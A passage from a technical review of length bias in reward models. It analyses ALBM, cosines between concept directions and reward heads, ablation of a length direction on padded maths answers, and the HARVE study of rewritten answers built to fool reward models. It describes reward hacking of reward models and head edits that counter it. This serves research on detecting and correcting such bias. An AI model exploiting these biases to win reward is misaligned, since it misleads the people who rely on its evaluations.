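Bu and colleagues object to treating all reliance on length as an error. People may want a long answer to an open-ended question and a short one to a factual question. Their own reward model, ALBM, keeps ODIN's two heads but retains the length head in the final score, with a weight a(x) that another head computes from the prompt:

r(x, y) = w_Q·h + a(x)(w_L·h)

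ALBM uses the same length and orthogonality loss terms as ODIN. It also applies a Bradley-Terry loss to each head, so the length head is trained to predict preferences as well as token counts. This makes w_L a less pure length direction than ODIN's, since any feature that predicts preferences can lower the length head's loss.

On WebGPT, ALBM reached 63.2 per cent accuracy, slightly above the ordinary model and well above the retrained ODIN. Its pooled rank correlation with length was −0.02, but it still favoured the longer response overall, the same combination found for ODIN on OpenAssistant. ALBM favoured the longer response in 69.5 per cent of the pairs where annotators had, and in 46.6 per cent of those where they had not. With Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B as starting models, however, its accuracy was slightly below that of the ordinary reward model.

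The evidence that ALBM adapts to the prompt is weaker. Bu and colleagues call a pair length-sensitive if the chosen response is the longer one, so the label depends on the annotator's choice rather than on the question. They also ran a more direct test on forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They measured each model's accuracy with the chosen response lengthened and the rejected one shortened, then with the reverse, and took the absolute difference. Across these categories, ALBM's differences followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than ODIN's did. Four categories is a small sample, and Bu and colleagues don't report the values of a(x).

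In ALBM's equation, the effective weight vector for a given prompt x is w_Q + a(x)w_L. If w_Q and w_L are perpendicular and have norm 1, the cosine between w_L and the effective vector is a(x)/√(1 + a(x)²), which is 0 when a(x) is 0, 0.45 when it is 0.5 and 0.71 when it is 1. One fixed direction can therefore represent length while its effect on the score varies widely between prompts, so finding such variation is not evidence against a single direction.

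An ordinary reward model has no a(x), and its w is the same for every prompt. If it rewards length only on some prompts, the difference must arise before the head. The hidden states of long and short answers must differ along w on those prompts and differ less, or not at all, on the others. The model could compress the states along its length direction where length is irrelevant, so that the direction represents something closer to useful length than to length. It could also leave that direction unchanged and offset it with other features that w weighs. A difference of means taken over many prompts averages across these cases, and its cosine with w does not distinguish them.

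## The angle between the length direction and the reward head

Nadaf's *reward-lens* measures this angle most directly. It reports a cosine between a verbosity direction and the reward head of 0.323 in Skywork v0.2 and −0.052 in ArmoRM. The Skywork cosine is large for a space with 4,096 dimensions, but it depends on the example answers that define the direction, and it doesn't measure how much of the reward comes from length.

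### Six concept directions

Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. For each concept, the library takes a set of contrast pairs, each with a prompt, a positive example that shows the concept and a negative example that doesn't. The concept direction is the difference between the mean hidden states of the positive and negative examples. Nadaf does not state how many pairs each concept had. The six concepts are the library's defaults, and Nadaf recommends that users supply their own.

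For each direction v, Nadaf computed the cosine with w. Nadaf then added αv to the hidden state at the response's last token, for α = −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and fitted a line to the resulting changes in score. The slope is the number of reward points gained per unit of α. The ratio columns in the table divide each slope by its cosine.

| Concept | Skywork v0.2: cosine | slope | ratio | ArmoRM: cosine | slope | ratio |
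|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | +0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | +0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | +0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | +0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | +0.0063 | 0.079 |

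### What the slopes add

Nadaf calls the slopes causal, and they do come from an intervention, but because the head is linear they are proportional to the cosines. Adding αv to the final hidden state changes the score by α(w·v), so the slope is w·v, which equals ‖w‖ times the cosine. Dividing slope by cosine should therefore give ‖w‖ for every direction. On Skywork v0.2 the six ratios all fall between 2.82 and 2.95, so one slope and the six cosines are enough to predict the other five slopes to within about 5 per cent.

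The identity is approximate here because the library by default adds v to the output of the last layer, which Llama models normalise before it reaches the head. Normalisation divides the output by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Unequal gains could change the angle between a direction and w, and Nadaf's cosines don't account for them. Since the ratios barely vary, normalisation seems to have rescaled all six directions by about the same factor. The slopes are a useful check on the cosines but add little else.

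The steady ratios also suggest that Nadaf kept the default layer, though the description of the experiment does not specify the layer. A vector added at an earlier layer would pass through attention and other nonlinear steps, and there is no reason to expect these to scale six directions equally.

At this point in the network, only the normalisation and a linear map remain, so small steps along even a random direction would give a nearly straight line. Nadaf's fitted lines would therefore be nearly straight whether or not the model represents verbosity linearly, although Nadaf treats their straightness as a strong signal that the concept is locally a linear direction.

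The slope alone also isn't enough to calculate how many points a verbose answer gains, because the gain depends on how far apart verbose and concise answers lie along v. The library computes this distance for the contrast pairs and calls it separability, but Nadaf's results table omits it.

### A shared component

The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or 0.016, so Skywork's verbosity cosine is about 21 standard deviations from zero. Chance is an implausible explanation, but random directions are a weak baseline because hidden states usually vary far more in some dimensions than in others. The head and the difference between almost any two kinds of text can both point partly along those dimensions.

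Hedging and confidence provide a better check because they are opposites. If moving towards one raises the score, moving towards the other should lower it. On Skywork v0.2, both have positive cosines with w, 0.245 and 0.261. If each direction is the sum of a part they share and a part that is equal and opposite in the two, the shared part contributes the average of the cosines, 0.253, and the opposed part contributes half their difference, 0.008. Almost none of the hedging direction's alignment with w would then come from hedging itself.

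The verbosity direction could contain the same shared part. If that part also contributed 0.253 to the verbosity cosine, only 0.07 of the 0.323 would be specific to verbosity. This subtraction is crude, since the shared part may be a different size in the verbosity direction. But the six cosines average 0.291, so verbosity doesn't stand out much from the other concepts.

One candidate for the shared part is general answer quality. Nadaf links the concept extractor to a curated set of preference pairs, in which Skywork v0.2 picks the preferred response 93.5 per cent of the time. If the positive examples also tend to be better or more complete answers, every concept direction will include a quality component. This is more plausible because directions with different labels can overlap a great deal in Skywork v0.2. When Nadaf extracted separate directions for four quality dimensions by contrasting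 preferred and rejected responses, the cosines between them ranged from 0.534 to 0.917.

Recomputing the verbosity cosine after removing the other five concept directions would show how much of it is specific to verbosity. Nadaf reports neither this recomputed cosine nor the cosines among the six directions.

### How the example pairs determine the cosine

The cosine between w and a difference of means is closely tied to the scores of the examples. Let δ̄ be the average difference between the hidden states of positive and negative examples, before rescaling. Because the head is linear, w·δ̄ is the average difference between their scores. Dividing by the two norms gives:

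cosine = (mean score of positive examples − mean score of negative examples) / (‖w‖ ‖δ̄‖)

In the toy example from the first section, the long answers average 15 points and the short ones 10, a difference of 5. Since ‖w‖ is √10 and ‖δ̄‖ is 5, the formula gives a cosine of 5/(5√10), or about 0.32, the same as before.

The cosine has the same sign as the average score gap between the two groups of examples that define the direction. Skywork's positive cosine means that the verbose examples scored higher on average than their counterparts, unless normalisation distorted the comparison. Anyone could have found this by scoring the examples, without access to hidden states. The geometry adds only the size of the score gap relative to the total distance between the two groups.

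*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a cosine can vary within a single model. The study tested eight reward models, including Skywork v0.2, on pairs of answers to questions about law and compliance. Each pair has a sound answer and a "hacked" version, which GPT-5-mini rewrote to contain one flaw that might fool a reward model. The two are almost the same length, with an average word-count ratio of 1.01.

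For each type of flaw, Liu and colleagues averaged the difference between hacked and sound hidden states and computed the cosine with w. They did this once with all the training pairs and once with only the "fooled" pairs, in which the reward model gave the hacked answer a higher score. These are the results for Skywork v0.2:

| Change in the hacked answer | All pairs | Fooled pairs | Cosine, all pairs | Cosine, fooled pairs |
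|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier legal jargon | 20 | 4 | −0.315 | +0.347 |
| Extra citations that add no support | 19 | 7 | −0.112 | +0.204 |
| One element of a legal test missing | 20 | 7 | −0.016 | +0.384 |
| Caveats and hedges removed | 20 | 12 | +0.096 | +0.230 |

The eight models gave 31 such comparisons. The cosine was negative in 17 of them when computed from all pairs, and positive in all 31 when computed from fooled pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that fooled pairs better isolate the direction that the model rewards. However, the formula above guarantees the positive sign, because if the hacked answer scores higher in every pair, the average gap and the cosine are both positive.

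None of these is a length direction, since the paired answers have nearly equal lengths. They are a useful comparison for the verbosity cosine because they use the same model and w. With about 20 pairs, a change in wording alone gave a cosine of −0.315, almost as large in magnitude as the verbosity cosine and opposite in sign.

The two papers also disagree about hedging. In the legal answers, the direction for removing hedges has a cosine of +0.096 with the reward head, so moving along it slightly raises the score. Nadaf's direction towards more hedging has a cosine of +0.245. The two papers can't both be measuring one fixed hedging direction. The verbosity direction could also vary with the choice of examples, and Nadaf reports only one set.

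### The paired length test

Nadaf also tested for length bias directly by scoring pairs of responses that had the same content, but with one three to four times as long as the other. Nadaf measured the effect with Cohen's d, which here is the average change in score from the shorter to the longer response, divided by the standard deviation of the changes. It was −1.13 for Skywork v0.2 and −0.02 for ArmoRM. Skywork v0.2 therefore scored the longer version lower on average, although its verbosity cosine is positive.

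The test used only three pairs, so a d of −1.13 corresponds to a t statistic of −1.96 with two degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.2. Nadaf describes the built-in pairs as diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends at least 30 pairs per bias. The d value also doesn't measure the size of the penalty in points, because a small drop that is similar in every pair can produce a large d.

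Fein and colleagues found lower scores for padded maths answers in newer models. This is somewhat better evidence of a penalty, but it is only indirect evidence about v0.2.

Even a real penalty would be compatible with the positive cosine, most simply because the two experiments used different examples. The verbose examples used to find the direction scored higher than their counterparts, while the lengthened responses in the paired test scored lower. If both experiments had used the same pairs, the formula in the previous subsection implies that the signs would have agreed, apart from the effect of normalisation.

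The geometry allows it too. Suppose lengthening a response changes its hidden state by δ, and let δ⊥ be the part of δ perpendicular to the length direction p. The score then changes by:

Δr = (p·w)(p·δ) + w·δ⊥

For example, if p·w is 0.9 and lengthening moves the state 2 units along p, the first term adds 1.8 points. If the longer version also repeats itself, and repetition moves the state in another direction that subtracts 3 points, the score falls by 1.2 overall. The cosine describes only the weight p·w in the first term, while the paired test measures the whole change in score.

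Skywork v0.2 shows the same reversal for two other biases. Confidence has a cosine of +0.261, but confident answers scored lower in the paired test (d = −2.08). Agreement has a cosine of +0.340, but the model scored flattering agreement with a false claim far below an honest correction (d = −5.82). Each test used two pairs. Nadaf suggests that the agreement result reverses because the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. This is reasonable on its own, but all three concepts with a close counterpart in the paired tests change sign. A shared quality component in the concept directions would explain all three reversals, but so would chance, because each test used only two or three pairs.

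Nadaf's online documentation gives a different figure for the same model, a length bias of "+0.34 reward per 100 tokens". The figure comes from a comment in a code example that illustrates the program's output, so it should not count as a measurement.

### ArmoRM's cosine

ArmoRM's verbosity cosine is −0.052, about three standard deviations from zero by the random-direction baseline. The cosine uses the unweighted mean of the 19 objective vectors, including verbosity itself, instead of the gated score.

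The slopes are more informative for ArmoRM than for Skywork v0.2. If they had come from the mean vector, the ratio of slope to cosine should again have been nearly constant, but it ranges from 0.046 to 0.102. The slopes therefore probably reflect the gated score. Rounding may also add some scatter, because Nadaf ran the models in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Verbosity is the only concept with a negative cosine and the only one with a negative slope, so two partly independent measurements give the same sign. The sign could still differ for other prompts, because the gate depends on the prompt.

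Nadaf describes ArmoRM's response to the concept directions as about 1 per cent of Skywork's. Most of that difference comes from the different scales of the two models' scores. In the helpfulness pairs from RewardBench, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 6.4 for Skywork v0.2 and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Dividing the helpfulness slopes by these gaps gives 0.13 and 0.10. For verbosity, the gaps were 5.2 and 0.05, and the scaled slopes are 0.18 and −0.06. This comparison is rough because one unit of α may be a bigger step, relative to the hidden states, in one model than in the other. Still, ArmoRM looks much more sensitive to verbosity than the raw slopes suggest.

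### From a cosine to a share of the reward

It is tempting to square the cosine of 0.323 and conclude that verbosity accounts for 10 per cent of Skywork's reward. To see when this would be right, split the hidden state into its part along the length direction p and the remainder, h⊥ = h − (p·h)p. The score becomes:

r = (p·w)(p·h) + w·h⊥ + b

Over any set of responses, its variance is:

Var(r) = (p·w)² Var(p·h) + Var(w·h⊥) + 2(p·w) Cov(p·h, w·h⊥)

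The first term is the variance from length alone. It depends on the cosine, because p·w is ‖w‖ times the cosine, and on the spread of responses along p. The second term is the variance from everything else. The third is non-zero when length correlates with other features that the head weighs. The squared cosine equals the length share only in special cases, such as when hidden states vary equally in every direction.

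A two-dimensional example shows how much the spread matters. Let the first coordinate of h represent quality and the second length, and let w = (0.95, 0.31). Since w has a norm of about 1, its cosine with the length direction is about 0.31, close to Skywork's figure. The spread (standard deviation) of quality is 1 throughout, so quality contributes 0.95², or about 0.90, to the variance of the reward.

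If length has a spread of 6 and is unrelated to quality, it contributes (0.31 × 6)², or about 3.46, which is 79 per cent of the total variance of 4.36. With the same model and cosine but a spread of only 0.5, length contributes 0.024, or about 3 per cent of the resulting total.

The table also includes cases where length and quality are correlated. The third column includes only the first term of the variance, because there is no unique way to divide the covariance term between length and quality.

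| Spread of length | Correlation of length with quality | Variance from length alone | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 79% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3% | 0.16 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 7% | 0.69 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 14% | −0.20 |

In the last row, longer answers tend to be worse, and they score lower on average even though the head gives length a positive weight. In this example, the correlation between reward and length can be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.89 with the same cosine.

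For the same reason, length could account for much of the variance in scores pooled over many prompts but very little of the variance among candidate answers to one prompt, which is what matters for choosing the best answer.

Calculating the share for Skywork v0.2 would require the variance of p·h and the covariance between p·h and w·h⊥, both over a stated set of responses. Nadaf reports neither. The library already records the final-token state of each response it analyses, so computing both for the paper's roughly 695 RewardBench pairs would take little extra work.

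## Removing the direction from answers matched for correctness

A cosine shows how the reward head weighs a direction, but not how often that weight decides which answer scores higher. Fein and colleagues tested this by ablating the length direction p and checking whether each reward model still preferred correct maths answers to incorrect ones. They used the three answers per problem described earlier: an ordinary correct solution (called concise), a padded rewrite of it, and an incorrect solution of ordinary length.

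Accuracy here is the percentage of problems for which the model scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. Fein and colleagues measured it once with the concise correct answer and once with the verbose one, against the same incorrect answer. They argue that an unbiased model should be equally accurate both times, because padding doesn't change whether an answer is right. A good correction should therefore leave accuracy with the concise answers unchanged and bring accuracy with the verbose answers to the same level.

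### Accuracy before and after ablation

The last two columns give verbose accuracy minus concise accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Concise: before | after | Verbose: before | after | Gap: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 | −13.9 | −3.1 |
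| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The change in verbose accuracy is statistically significant in every model except Skywork V2 Llama 8B. None of the changes in concise accuracy is significant, including DeBERTa's 3.7-point fall. Fein and colleagues do not state how many problems they used. If one treats the accuracies before and after ablation as independent samples, the pattern of significant and non-significant changes implies between about 220 and 1,400 problems. Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence of a real change.

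### Ablation as an edit to the head

With a linear head, ablation changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p), as the first section showed. Grouping the terms that multiply h shows that this is the same as changing the head's weights:

r′ = w·h − (p·h)(w·p) + b = (w − (w·p)p)·h + b

Replacing w with w′ = w − (w·p)p, while leaving the hidden states unchanged, therefore gives the same scores as ablation. In the toy example, w is (3, −1) and p is (0.6, 0.8), so w′ is (2.4, −1.8). Applying w′ to the original states gives the same four scores as ablation.

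For a correct answer with state h_c and an incorrect one with state h_i, ablation changes the difference in score by:

−(w·p)(p·h_c − p·h_i)

Concise accuracy barely moves after ablation because the concise correct answers and the incorrect ones differ by only 13 words on average, while the verbose answers are 293 words longer than the incorrect ones. If p·h grows roughly linearly with length, ablation should shift the concise comparison by about a twentieth as much as the verbose one. Stable concise accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ablation leaves the model's other judgements intact. Verbose accuracy after ablation is better evidence, because the two answers differ greatly in length and w′ still picks the correct one 70 to 81 per cent of the time in the four newer models.

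The arithmetic also guarantees part of the improvement in verbose accuracy. The direction p is parallel to the average difference between verbose and concise states, so removing the component along p makes that difference zero. On the pairs that define p, a linear head must then give verbose and concise answers the same mean score. In the toy example, the means go from 15 for long answers and 10 for short ones to 9 for both. The same would happen with any other contrast, such as polite and rude answers, whatever the direction represented.

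Accuracy is less constrained, since it depends on how the model scores individual pairs as well as on the means. The guarantee is also only approximate for problems outside the set that defines p. For a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Fein and colleagues computed directions on one split and tested them on another, but they don't say whether they did the same for these answers.

### The newer models penalise padding

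In all four newer models, padding a correct answer makes the model less likely to score it above an incorrect one, and ablation partly reverses the loss. Because p points from concise towards verbose, p·h should nearly always be larger for the verbose answer than for the incorrect one. By the formula above, ablation then raises accuracy only if w·p is negative. Fein and colleagues report no cosines, but the changes in accuracy indicate the sign of w·p. It is almost certainly negative for the AllenAI model and the two Qwen-based Skywork models. It is probably negative for Skywork V2 Llama 8B too, but the change in accuracy there is too small to be sure.

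The AllenAI model's accuracy falls from 81.2 to 56.2 per cent when the correct answers are verbose, so in at least a quarter of the problems, padding the correct answer drops its score below that of the incorrect one. Ablation recovers 19.3 of the 25 points. In the two Qwen-based models it recovers 10.4 of 13.9 points and 8.4 of 11.8. In the smaller of these, Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B, a second classifier could still predict length fairly well after one removal. But ablation recovers almost as large a share of the loss there as in the 8-billion-parameter version, so the head probably makes little use of the remaining length information.

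Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to developers overcorrecting when they curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. This is plausible, but the only model in the comparison trained without such curation is DeBERTa, which is also older, smaller and built differently. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the curation. The penalty also doesn't apply to length in general. On the more varied responses in RewardBench 2, the same four models tend to give longer responses higher scores.

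Fein and colleagues don't report checking that the rewrites stayed correct, so some of the penalty may not be a bias. If a rewrite introduced a mistake, a good reward model should lower its score, but the test would count this as a penalty for length. Ablation would hide some of these cases, because the average difference between verbose and concise states includes the effect of any mistakes.

### Skywork V2 Llama 8B

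Length can be read almost perfectly from the hidden states of both Llama-based models, yet removing the length direction raises verbose accuracy by only 2.1 points in Skywork V2 Llama 8B, about a ninth of the gain in the AllenAI model. The simplest explanation is that preference training gave the direction much more weight in the AllenAI model's score. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of this weight, because a model with wide score gaps between right and wrong answers could weight length heavily and still change few of its choices when the direction is removed. But Skywork V2 Llama 8B has the lowest concise accuracy of the four newer models, which gives no sign that its gaps are unusually wide.

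Ablation leaves 5.5 points of this model's original 7.5-point gap. The remaining gap probably comes from how scores vary around the mean rather than from a second direction, because ablation makes the mean scores of verbose and concise answers equal, or nearly equal on new problems. Rewriting may raise some scores and lower others. If the score differences between correct and incorrect answers followed a normal distribution with the same mean for both versions, a spread about a third wider for verbose answers would produce accuracies of 75.3 and 69.8 per cent. Publishing the scores as well as the accuracies would settle this.

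### DeBERTa's preference for padding

DeBERTa scores the correct answer higher 83.7 per cent of the time when that answer is verbose, but only 49.5 per cent of the time when it is concise, which is no better than guessing. Ablating the direction that separates padded answers from ordinary ones lowers verbose accuracy to 46.6 per cent, so almost all of the model's apparent skill at maths came from that direction.

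This is unsurprising given the training data. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the model's documentation page, lists four datasets: WebGPT, comparisons of summaries, synthetic instructions, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue. None focuses on maths. Earlier researchers also found that reward models trained on WebGPT or the Anthropic dialogues learned a strong correlation with length.

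DeBERTa's concise accuracy fits the length explanation less well. The incorrect answers are slightly longer than the concise correct ones, so removing a preference for length should have raised this accuracy a little. Instead, it fell by 3.7 points. The fall isn't significant and may be noise, but it could also mean that p tracks signs of rewriting better than it tracks small differences in length.

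### DeBERTa's extra nonlinear layer

The equivalence between ablation and editing w requires a linear head. Reward models built on Llama and Qwen normally have one, but DeBERTa does not. OpenAssistant's page loads the model through a standard class for sequence classification in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. In a copy of the relevant code, Hugging Face's *modelling deberta v2*, the main network's output goes through a component called a pooler before it reaches the linear classifier. The documentation of MindNLP, another library with a version of this code, shows what the pooler does. It takes the hidden state of the first token, applies a full matrix of weights, and passes each resulting number through an activation function. According to Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v2* documentation, the default function is GELU, a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative inputs and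 close to the input itself for large positive ones. The score is therefore:

r = u·g(Dh + c) + b

Here h is the first token's state, D and c are the pooler's weights and constants, g applies GELU to each coordinate, and u and b belong to the classifier.

Ablating p from h is still equivalent to editing weights, but the edit now replaces D with D − (Dp)pᵀ. The change in score depends on all of h and no longer equals −(p·h)(w·p), so no single vector w has a cosine with p that describes it. Equal mean scores are also no longer guaranteed.

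The value that ablation gives p·h also matters because of the nonlinear layer. In a linear model, setting p·h to zero produces the same ranking as setting it to its average over all answers, because the scores differ only by a constant, but in DeBERTa the two rankings could differ. If p·h is usually far from zero, the pooler would also receive inputs unlike any it received in training when p·h is set to zero.

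It's unclear where Fein and colleagues intervened in DeBERTa. They describe taking the hidden state at the last non-padding token for every model, but the standard DeBERTa pooler uses only the first token, so ablating the last token's final state would leave the score unchanged. Since verbose accuracy fell by 37 points, they must have used a different position, a modified model or the pooler's output. If they used the pooler's output, only the linear classifier comes after it, and the identity holds with the pooled vector in place of h. In any of these cases, the intervention removed DeBERTa's advantage on verbose answers, so the uncertainty affects only the geometric interpretation.

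Many of the verbose answers may also have been too long for DeBERTa. Its documentation gives a default maximum of 512 tokens, and the verbose answers average 477 words, which is usually more than 512 tokens even without the question. Fein and colleagues don't mention cutting off long inputs. If they did cut them off, DeBERTa may have scored many verbose solutions with the final answer missing. That would matter more for a model that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

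### What the head uses and how the network computes it

For the models with linear heads, ablation is a narrow causal test. It changes the hidden state and measures the exact effect on the score, which shows how much the head relies on the component along p. It doesn't identify how earlier layers produce that component. Ablation would give the same result whether the network counted tokens, tracked positions or responded to the number of explained steps, as long as the final hidden states were the same. Fein and colleagues accept this limit. They call their method mechanistic because removing a direction measurably changes the reward, and they don't claim to explain the circuits behind it.

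Shinoda and colleagues studied the earlier computation by locating the neurons most strongly correlated with each bias in their reward models, taking the 500 most positive and the 500 most negative correlations. For length, most of these neurons are in query projections, which help determine which other tokens a given token draws information from. For other biases, many are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Experiments on the final hidden state could not have found this difference. It suggests that length information depends on gathering evidence from across the response, although correlation alone doesn't show that those neurons compute it.

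Changing the hidden state also differs from changing the length of the text. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares several authors with the ablation study, describes a general form of such corrections as associational. Such a correction removes the part of the reward that correlates with a feature in a particular set of responses, which can differ from the part the feature causes. In the maths answers, extra words always come with extra explanation, so ablating p removes the effect of both.

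### Controls that would strengthen the result

Fein and colleagues do not report removing a random direction as a control. This would rule out the possibility that almost any edit to the hidden state improves verbose accuracy, but it is an easy test to pass because a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so removing it would change very little. Removing other meaningful directions would be a stricter test. Fein and colleagues had already computed directions for hedging and for the position of the correct answer, but they report the effect on these maths answers only for the length direction. If removing the hedging direction also raised the AllenAI model's verbose accuracy by 15 or 20 points, the improvement would not be specific to verbosity.

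They also report no direction computed from padding that adds length but no content. One could lengthen each correct solution by repeating finished steps or restating the question, then compute a new difference of means. Ablating that direction and rescoring the original verbose answers would help separate the effect of length from that of added detail. If verbose accuracy recovered about as much as before, the penalty would more likely come from the amount of text. A much smaller recovery would point to the explanation and context that the rewrites were prompted to add. Repetition also affects quality, so it would be best to try several kinds of padding.

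The test also has no verbose answers that are meant to be incorrect, so any edit that raises the scores of long answers will raise verbose accuracy, even if the model has become worse at judging maths. Padding the incorrect solutions with the same prompt would allow a comparison between concise correct answers and verbose incorrect ones. A successful ablation should raise accuracy on verbose correct answers in the newer models without making them more likely to score verbose incorrect answers above concise correct ones. For DeBERTa, the same comparison before ablation would show directly how often padding outweighs correctness.

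## Whether it is one direction, and whether it encodes length

In the four newer models, ablation left part of the accuracy gap between verbose and concise answers. Variation in individual scores may explain this, but the hidden state could also encode length in more than one dimension, or the ablated direction could represent something that only correlates with length.

### Length left over after one removal

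After Fein and colleagues projected out one classifier's direction, a second classifier could still partly separate verbose answers from concise ones in most models. A single length direction could still explain this, because a classifier gives less weight to noisy coordinates, so its direction can miss part of the shift that length causes.

Suppose that going from concise to verbose shifts a two-dimensional state by (4, 4), so the only length direction is (1, 1)/√2. Suppose also that unrelated variation is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second. The best classifier weights the first coordinate nine times as heavily as the second and has an AUC of 0.999. Projecting out the classifier's direction removes only part of the shift, so a new classifier still has an AUC of 0.80, slightly above the highest AUC that Fein and colleagues measured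 after one removal. Projecting out (1, 1)/√2 instead would make the two groups identical. A better test would remove the difference of means p and then measure the AUC on answers to other questions, because removing p makes the two means equal on the answers used to compute it.

Even if length occupies several dimensions, a linear head combines them into one number. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the length subspace, which contains all linear combinations of the length directions. Removing the whole subspace changes the head's weights from w to w − Pw. Removing the single direction u = Pw/‖Pw‖ gives the same weights. For example, if w = (3, 4, 12) and the first two coordinates encode length, then u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and removing either u or both coordinates leaves (0, 0, 12).

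The score therefore depends on only one direction in the subspace, no matter how many dimensions a probe can find. But a difference of means may not point along u. If p were (1, 0, 0), ablation would leave (0, 4, 12), and the score would still depend on length through the second coordinate.

### Several directions in HARVE

In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues conclude that a multidimensional subspace describes reward hacking better than isolated surface cues do. Their full benchmark has 1,203 pairs of sound and hacked answers, covering 13 kinds of flaw. Their method edits the reward head:

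1. For each reward model, choose the three or four kinds of flaw in the legal and compliance answers on which it does worst.
2. For each flaw, compute a difference-of-means direction from the fooled pairs alone.
3. Compute the matrix P that projects onto the subspace spanned by these directions.
4. Replace w with w − αPw, choosing the strength α on separate pairs.

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary ablation of the subspace. The chosen values of α ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited head penalises what the original head rewarded along u. On the targeted flaws, the edited models preferred the sound answer more often than the original models in all eight cases, and they beat models fine-tuned on the same pairs. The individual results average to a gain of 24 percentage points over the original models, although the paper's text gives 21.1.

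These gains don't show that several directions work better than one, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the full subspace with a single direction averaged over the flaws. Each of the three directions also came from a different flaw, so length could still have only one direction.

The paper's "style direction" is more relevant to length. Liu and colleagues took sound answers from outside the targeted categories and subtracted the mean hidden state of the shortest quarter, by token count, from that of the longest quarter. The result is a length direction by the definition used here. The hacking directions had a mean cosine of 0.40 with the style direction across the eight models, although hacked answers were only about 8 tokens longer on average. Within pairs, the projection onto the style direction had a mean correlation of only 0.20 with the difference in token count. Liu and colleagues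 conclude that the direction captures style and elaboration, not simply token length.

This is probably right, but the low correlation is weak evidence for it. The paired answers have nearly equal lengths by design, and when lengths barely vary, other differences dominate the projection. In Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B, the correlation was 0.74 for answers with invented sources, which were 44 tokens longer on average. It was −0.02 for answers with caveats removed, where 85 per cent of pairs differed by at most five tokens. But for answers with extra citations, which were also 28 to 43 tokens longer on average, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.55 across models. With about 20 pairs per flaw, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.25. The longest and shortest answers also respond to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect topic.

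Liu and colleagues then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder. Removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, removing the remainders raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole hacking directions raised it by 16.7 points. The researchers infer that several directions interact to produce reward hacking.

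However, a linear head has no interactions, and vector arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Let the first coordinate be style and the second a flaw, with w = (2, 0), and let the hacked answer differ from the sound one by (0, 2). The two answers score the same. Removing either coordinate leaves the scores tied, because the answers don't differ in style and the flaw has zero weight. Removing the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 turns w into (1, −1), so the hacked answer now scores 2 points lower than the sound one. The edit helps because it gives the flaw a negative weight, even though the flaw's original weight was zero.

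### Looking for a length feature with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can look for a length feature without contrast pairs by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry has its own direction d, and the dot product w·d gives its weight in the reward. A brief search found no sparse-autoencoder study of a reward model that reports a length feature. Nadaf includes the tool in *reward-lens* but lists the experiment as future work.

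*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model whose linear head acts on dictionary entries instead of the hidden state. The dictionary comes from a layer halfway through a Llama 3 model, and SARM discards the later layers. The 8-billion-parameter version has about 65,000 entries, of which at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o described the entries based on passages that activated them, linking some to calculations and programming and others to ethical considerations.

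This labelling method could easily miss length, because a passage rarely shows how long the whole response is. Sparse dictionaries also suit properties that few texts have, and every response has a length, so an autoencoder might split one length direction into separate entries for medium and long answers. The lack of a reported length feature is therefore only weak evidence against a single direction.

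A feature can also represent something simpler than its label suggests. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. The entries selected for separating the two groups did so cleanly. However, a classifier that used only the text had an AUC of 0.84, and one that used only length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether the final answer was boxed had an AUC of 0.70. Length alone gave 0.60, even though the median high-reward solution had 1,211 words and the median low-reward one had 453. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the entries mostly reflect whether a solution is complete rather than the quality of its reasoning.

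The padded maths answers need a similar check. Among answers of nearly equal length, one could test whether p·h is higher for those that end with a summary or explain more steps. If it is, the direction represents more than length.

### A curved relation between reward and token count

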